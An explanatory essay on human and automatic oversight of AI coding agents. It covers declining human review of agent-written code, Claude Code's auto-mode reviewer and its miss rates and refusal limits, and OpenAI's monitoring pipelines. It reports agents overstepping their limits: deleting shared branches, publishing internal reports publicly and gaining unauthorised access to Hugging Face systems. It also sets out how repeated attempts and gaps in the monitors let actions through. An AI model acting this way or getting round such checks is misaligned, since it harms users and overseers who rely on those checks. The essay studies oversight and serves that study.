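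In March, Anthropic wrote that the automatic reviewer could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users check risky changes to live systems themselves. Some customers do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer profile published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. His reviews may be much better than those measured in the experiment, because he chose to check and knows what he could lose.

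The closest independent comparison is the group in Yan's study that approved every action separately. They blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94 per cent of the required actions. The overreach included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them approved and many people might welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 per cent.

Those people reviewed only 18 requests, all written in plain language with the recipient or the amount of money included. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, which regularly reminded people to pay attention. They spent about eight seconds on each request. A developer reviewing hundreds of terse commands, almost none of them dangerous, has a harder job, but the difference between 13.6 and 60 per cent suggests that the design of the prompts matters a lot.

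Users can also step in without being prompted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they interrupted or redirected agents during a task, and 73.9 per cent said they reviewed the changes an agent had made. Someone who interrupts and reviews well can safely be careless about prompts, as long as the agent's mistakes are reversible.

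### More code to check

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. Other people can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it, and the changes become part of the project when someone merges them. Agents now write many pull requests.

Anthropic found that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

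*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change that a person submitted at Meta rose by 105.9 per cent in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. These figures imply about three times as much code per developer. Agents accounted for over 80 per cent of the rise in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

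Outside the large companies, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders found that 45 per cent considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a bottleneck.

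Economists with no such product to sell have reached a similar conclusion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that AI's large gains in writing code shrink considerably by the time software reaches users, because people still have to do other steps in between. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, argues that companies now produce code faster than developers can read it, and cites a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms as support.

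### How much code goes in unreviewed?

The most detailed record of how AI-written code affects review comes from one mid-sized software company, which in June 2025 set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

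The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while about half continued to get a person's approval without a comment. These percentages hide the growth in volume. If the starting figures also describe early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time the company had:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
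|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with their greater numbers. But there were far more new pull requests than they could examine this way, so most of the extra ones were approved without comment or received no human review. Automatic reviewers handled much of the rest, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

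AI-written pull requests at this company were about as likely as comparable human ones to get a human review. The decline affected all code, including code people wrote themselves. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, so the change may have been faster there than elsewhere.

In public projects, by contrast, human review of agents' work became more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards that for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14 per cent. They attribute the fall to projects being willing at first to merge agents' work unchecked, and later treating it much like anyone else's.

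Other studies of agents' pull requests give quite different impressions, largely because they count different things. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that 71 per cent of agents' pull requests got a review, slightly more than human ones in the same projects. But agents alone reviewed 58 per cent of these, so people visibly took part in reviewing only about 30 per cent of all the agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests, 79 per cent of which showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. For OpenAI's Codex, only 1 of 167 showed either. Some of the pull requests with no such sign were presumably small changes that someone read and found correct without leaving any record of it.

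*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) provides the best evidence that people can be stricter with agents than with each other. In five projects, people other than the author approved 35 per cent of agents' pull requests and 53 per cent of human ones. The projects merged about 95 per cent of the approved pull requests of each kind. Without such approval, they merged only 12 per cent of agents' pull requests but 61 per cent of human ones, usually because the human author merged the request themselves. These figures imply that about 19 per cent of merged agent-written changes lacked outside approval, compared with 36 per cent of human-written ones.

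Agarwal and colleagues note that the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests. They also note that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than human work, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. The case for counting the developer as a reviewer is that they did not write the code and may see it with fresh eyes. But they also want the task finished, and will probably not notice if their original instructions were mistaken. A colleague with no stake in the change is a better check, so the cautious choice is to count the developer as the author.

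### Comments, waiting times and defects

Even when a person reviews an agent's code, the review may be brief. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of the reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest. It rose less between the first and second halves of each person's record, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved.

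Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, because approvals of agents' code rose while comments fell and pull requests waited longer for a review. They argue that someone who trusted the agent more would still inspect its code as closely. But comments could also have fallen because the code got better and careful reviewers had less to comment on. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

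*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a longer period in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Some of the rest probably contained undeclared AI-written code. Longer pull requests could account for part of the fall. If they doubled in length, as changes at Meta did, and reviewers wrote as many comments on each as before, the rate per line would halve. Reviewers would then be examining each line less closely because they had more lines to check, not because they had lost interest.

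None of these studies measured how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues measured the wait between the opening of a pull request and its review, and the median rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's record to 13.5 in the second. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from the first human review to merging. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments, which suggests that reviewers were not approving them without scrutiny. A pull request can wait all day for a two-minute review, so the longer waits are better evidence of a queue than of careful reading.

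If people were missing many more faults, some of the damage should appear later. He and colleagues looked for it in reverts, changes that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly while human review thinned. In the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code than a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about faults that take months to surface, or about code that works but that nobody at the company understands.

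A steady revert rate could mean that people still catch most serious faults, that agents make fewer of them, or that automatic reviewers catch what people now miss. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could put a known fault into some pull requests, as Anthropic put a dangerous command into each session, and count how many reviewers noticed. Until someone does this, human review of agents' code has no measured catch rate to compare with the 13.6 per cent for permission prompts.

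## Automatic reviewers that pass only some actions to people

When Anthropic found that people approved nearly every permission prompt, it stopped sending them most of the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules settle some actions and a second AI model judges the rest. A person normally sees an action only if the agent asks for help or is refused repeatedly. OpenAI uses other models to read records of its agents' actions and passes a small number of cases to its staff. Both arrangements leave people with much less to review, but people then depend on the automatic reviewer to notice problems in what they no longer read.

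### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a programmer using Claude Code in auto mode asks it to "clean up old branches", meaning out-of-date parallel versions of a project. Auto mode lets the agent read files without a check because reading changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Narrow standing permissions, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

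Nearly everything else goes to the automatic reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The reviewer first gives a one-word verdict, and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. Otherwise the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes a final decision.

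In this example, the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The reviewer should block the command because the deletion is permanent and the request was vague. The programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic adapted the case from its internal log of incidents.

The reviewer applies more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. At Anthropic, for instance, the reviewer stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. By August Anthropic had designed the reviewer never to approve sending secrets or private code outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

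The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hidden instructions, and a separate check warns the agent about such instructions. So if the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the removed material, the reviewer did worse on cases where agents had gone too far.

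### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally keeps working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody is there to ask, it shuts the agent down.

These limits matter because an agent that keeps trying may eventually get through. Suppose the reviewer misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests, and attempts are independent. An agent that made three dangerous attempts would get at least one through 43 per cent of the time, and one that made twenty would almost always succeed. These figures are likely too high, because a reviewer that recognises a deletion once will probably recognise it again. Even so, twenty refusals is a generous allowance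 for a misbehaving agent. It makes more sense as an allowance for false alarms, since at the reviewer's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a harmless agent would collect twenty refusals in about 5,000 actions.

Once a session reaches either limit, the decision returns to someone who may not have looked at the session for hours. Anthropic's paid testers caught few dangerous commands when they reviewed prompts themselves. A prompt that follows three refusals is rarer and more alarming than an ordinary one, so people may read it more carefully, but Anthropic does not report how many of these actions they approve.

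### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through other cloud services still had to turn it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps the following week on the same three plans, extending it well beyond programming.

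In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action, but in August it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Both judgments can be right, since most users were probably not careful reviewers. But a default also applies to careful reviewers, who have to know to change it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, because business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests.

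### What the automatic reviewer misses

Anthropic has reported several miss rates, which vary a good deal with the test:

| Test of the automatic reviewer | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of agents going too far (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' prompts (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
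| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August) | Not given | 7% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of these attacks before Anthropic improved it. The tests used different cases, so the table does not show a trend. The real cases were the hardest, perhaps because the agent was trying to help and its actions looked like sensible problem-solving. The test included only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

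Some of these misses come from reducing false alarms. The quick first verdict alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second look cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent, which spares about 810 harmless actions in every 10,000, but it let through about ten more of every hundred dangerous ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which did not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had earlier approved a similar action, but not this one. The assistant under-secretaries of 1903 risked the same mistake when they settled papers by predicting what the minister would want.

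Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack its agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude models running without permission checks, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the reviewer.

### Harm in real sessions

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from May and June 2026. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source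 code as 10.

Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 in auto mode. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse overall. It would look worse whenever the system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen because agents can work longer in auto mode, which gives the system more to flag. But a longer session may also get more work done, in which case harm per completed task would be a fairer measure.

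Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random either. Auto mode was still optional, and users who followed the company's March warning about critical systems would have kept their riskiest work in manual mode, which would have made manual review look worse. Many manual-mode users also had broad standing permissions, so some of the harm in their sessions may have come from commands they never saw.

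The grading adds more uncertainty. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or compare the model's grades with people's. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference between the two modes, but the grader may also have treated them differently. For example, if it sometimes counted a click on "yes" as an explicit request, it would have undercounted unrequested harm in manual sessions, and the true gap would be larger.

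A better study would assign users to a mode at random and grade a sample of all their sessions, flagged or not. The existing figures, together with the planted commands, make it likely that auto mode is safer for the average user, but the figures are poor evidence of how much safer it is.

### Reading the whole record

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harm that depends on several of them. An agent might send a contractor ten files, each harmless alone, that together reveal a company's customer list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company paused access to the model after it behaved in ways earlier tests had not revealed. It then added a monitor that reads the whole record of a session as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user,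 who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged everything the new safeguards missed to be low severity.

OpenAI was already reviewing its coding agents' sessions after they ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that a model examined the agents' actions and internal reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. According to AiNews, the system had covered tens of millions of records in about five months. It sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

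If "tens of millions" means 20 million, people saw one record in 20,000, or about seven a day. Reading all of them at five minutes each would have taken about 1,400 people working eight hours every day. With seven alerts a day, one person could spend an hour on each. But the number of alerts, like an approval rate, does not show the catch rate, because nobody looked at the records that the monitor did not flag.

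By October OpenAI had put more automatic stages before human review. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal signals, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. For models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, the company now monitors every evaluation and every reward-based training run. Extra stages save people's time, but each one can discard a real case. If each of the four automatic stages received only what the previous one had passed on, and kept 90 per cent of the real cases, people would see about 66 per cent of them. Outside researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 found gaps in it.

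OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. Depending on how a customer's software connects to OpenAI, the monitor may be able to stop the agent, may only send an alert, or may not cover the request. Someone should look into each alert, but an alert does not establish that the agent did anything wrong. It may give no reason, so the customer needs its own records to judge the case. OpenAI still tells customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

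### Proofs that nobody has to read

Machine-checked proof is the clearest case in which nobody needs to read the whole proof. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2026 Anthropic published such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept the result without following the argument, however long it is.

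A proof checker catches every invalid step, however long the proof is, unless the checker has a fault, whereas a model that reviews an agent's actions estimates whether each step is acceptable. Designers usually keep the essential part of a checker small so that people can examine it closely.

A person must still check that the formal statement is the intended one. If the author had accidentally restricted n to even numbers, the checker would have accepted a valid proof of a weaker theorem. In Lean, a widely used proof language, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a statement involving subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects. The person also needs to check which assumptions the proof relies on, because an author can add an unproved one.

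For Fermat's theorem this is fairly quick, since the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the author has proved.

Most agent actions have no exact specification to check them against. Nobody has precisely defined "clean up old branches", for example, and the automatic reviewer's most common mistake was misjudging what the user had agreed to. For some software, programmers can write an exact specification and use a checker to confirm that the code meets it. They still have to read the specification, so this saves time only if it is shorter or easier to understand than the code.

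### What is left for people

People still have to set the rules. By default, Claude Code's reviewer trusts only the project the agent is working on, so a company has to list the other servers and services that belong to it. A mistake in that list affects every later decision that relies on it.

During an OpenAI evaluation, agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects to describing the agents as "going rogue", because this obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Developers train agents to persist, and OpenAI had given these agents considerable freedom to choose their methods, a freedom that Singh and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion".

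A person may also have to read the actions that the automatic reviewer blocks, and most of these will be false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reported in March, the automatic reviewer would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who read all 48 would find five out of six harmless, and might start approving them out of habit. Still, it is much easier to stay alert when one action in six is dangerous than when one in a thousand is.

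The other two dangerous actions would be among the roughly 9,950 that the reviewer allowed. If a person read 500 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare harms, though it is better at revealing common mistakes, such as a rule that regularly allows something the company would rather forbid.

Planted test cases need far less reading. If the reviewer stops 89 of 100 planted commands, its catch rate for commands of that kind is probably between 81 and 94 per cent. A company could also plant harmless imitations among the prompts its employees see, to check whether the employees are still reading them. But real mistakes may not resemble the planted ones, as the higher miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real cases suggests.

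OpenAI combines these methods. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as only one source of evidence, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing creditworthiness and some police work, so an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the article. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.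 Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone relying on the duty should check the current text.

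Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where in most cases two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could use an automatic reviewer that sends people only the doubtful cases, as long as those people can still understand what the system is doing and step in. The duty to make oversight effective should count against a design that leaves people clicking "yes" to everything, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.
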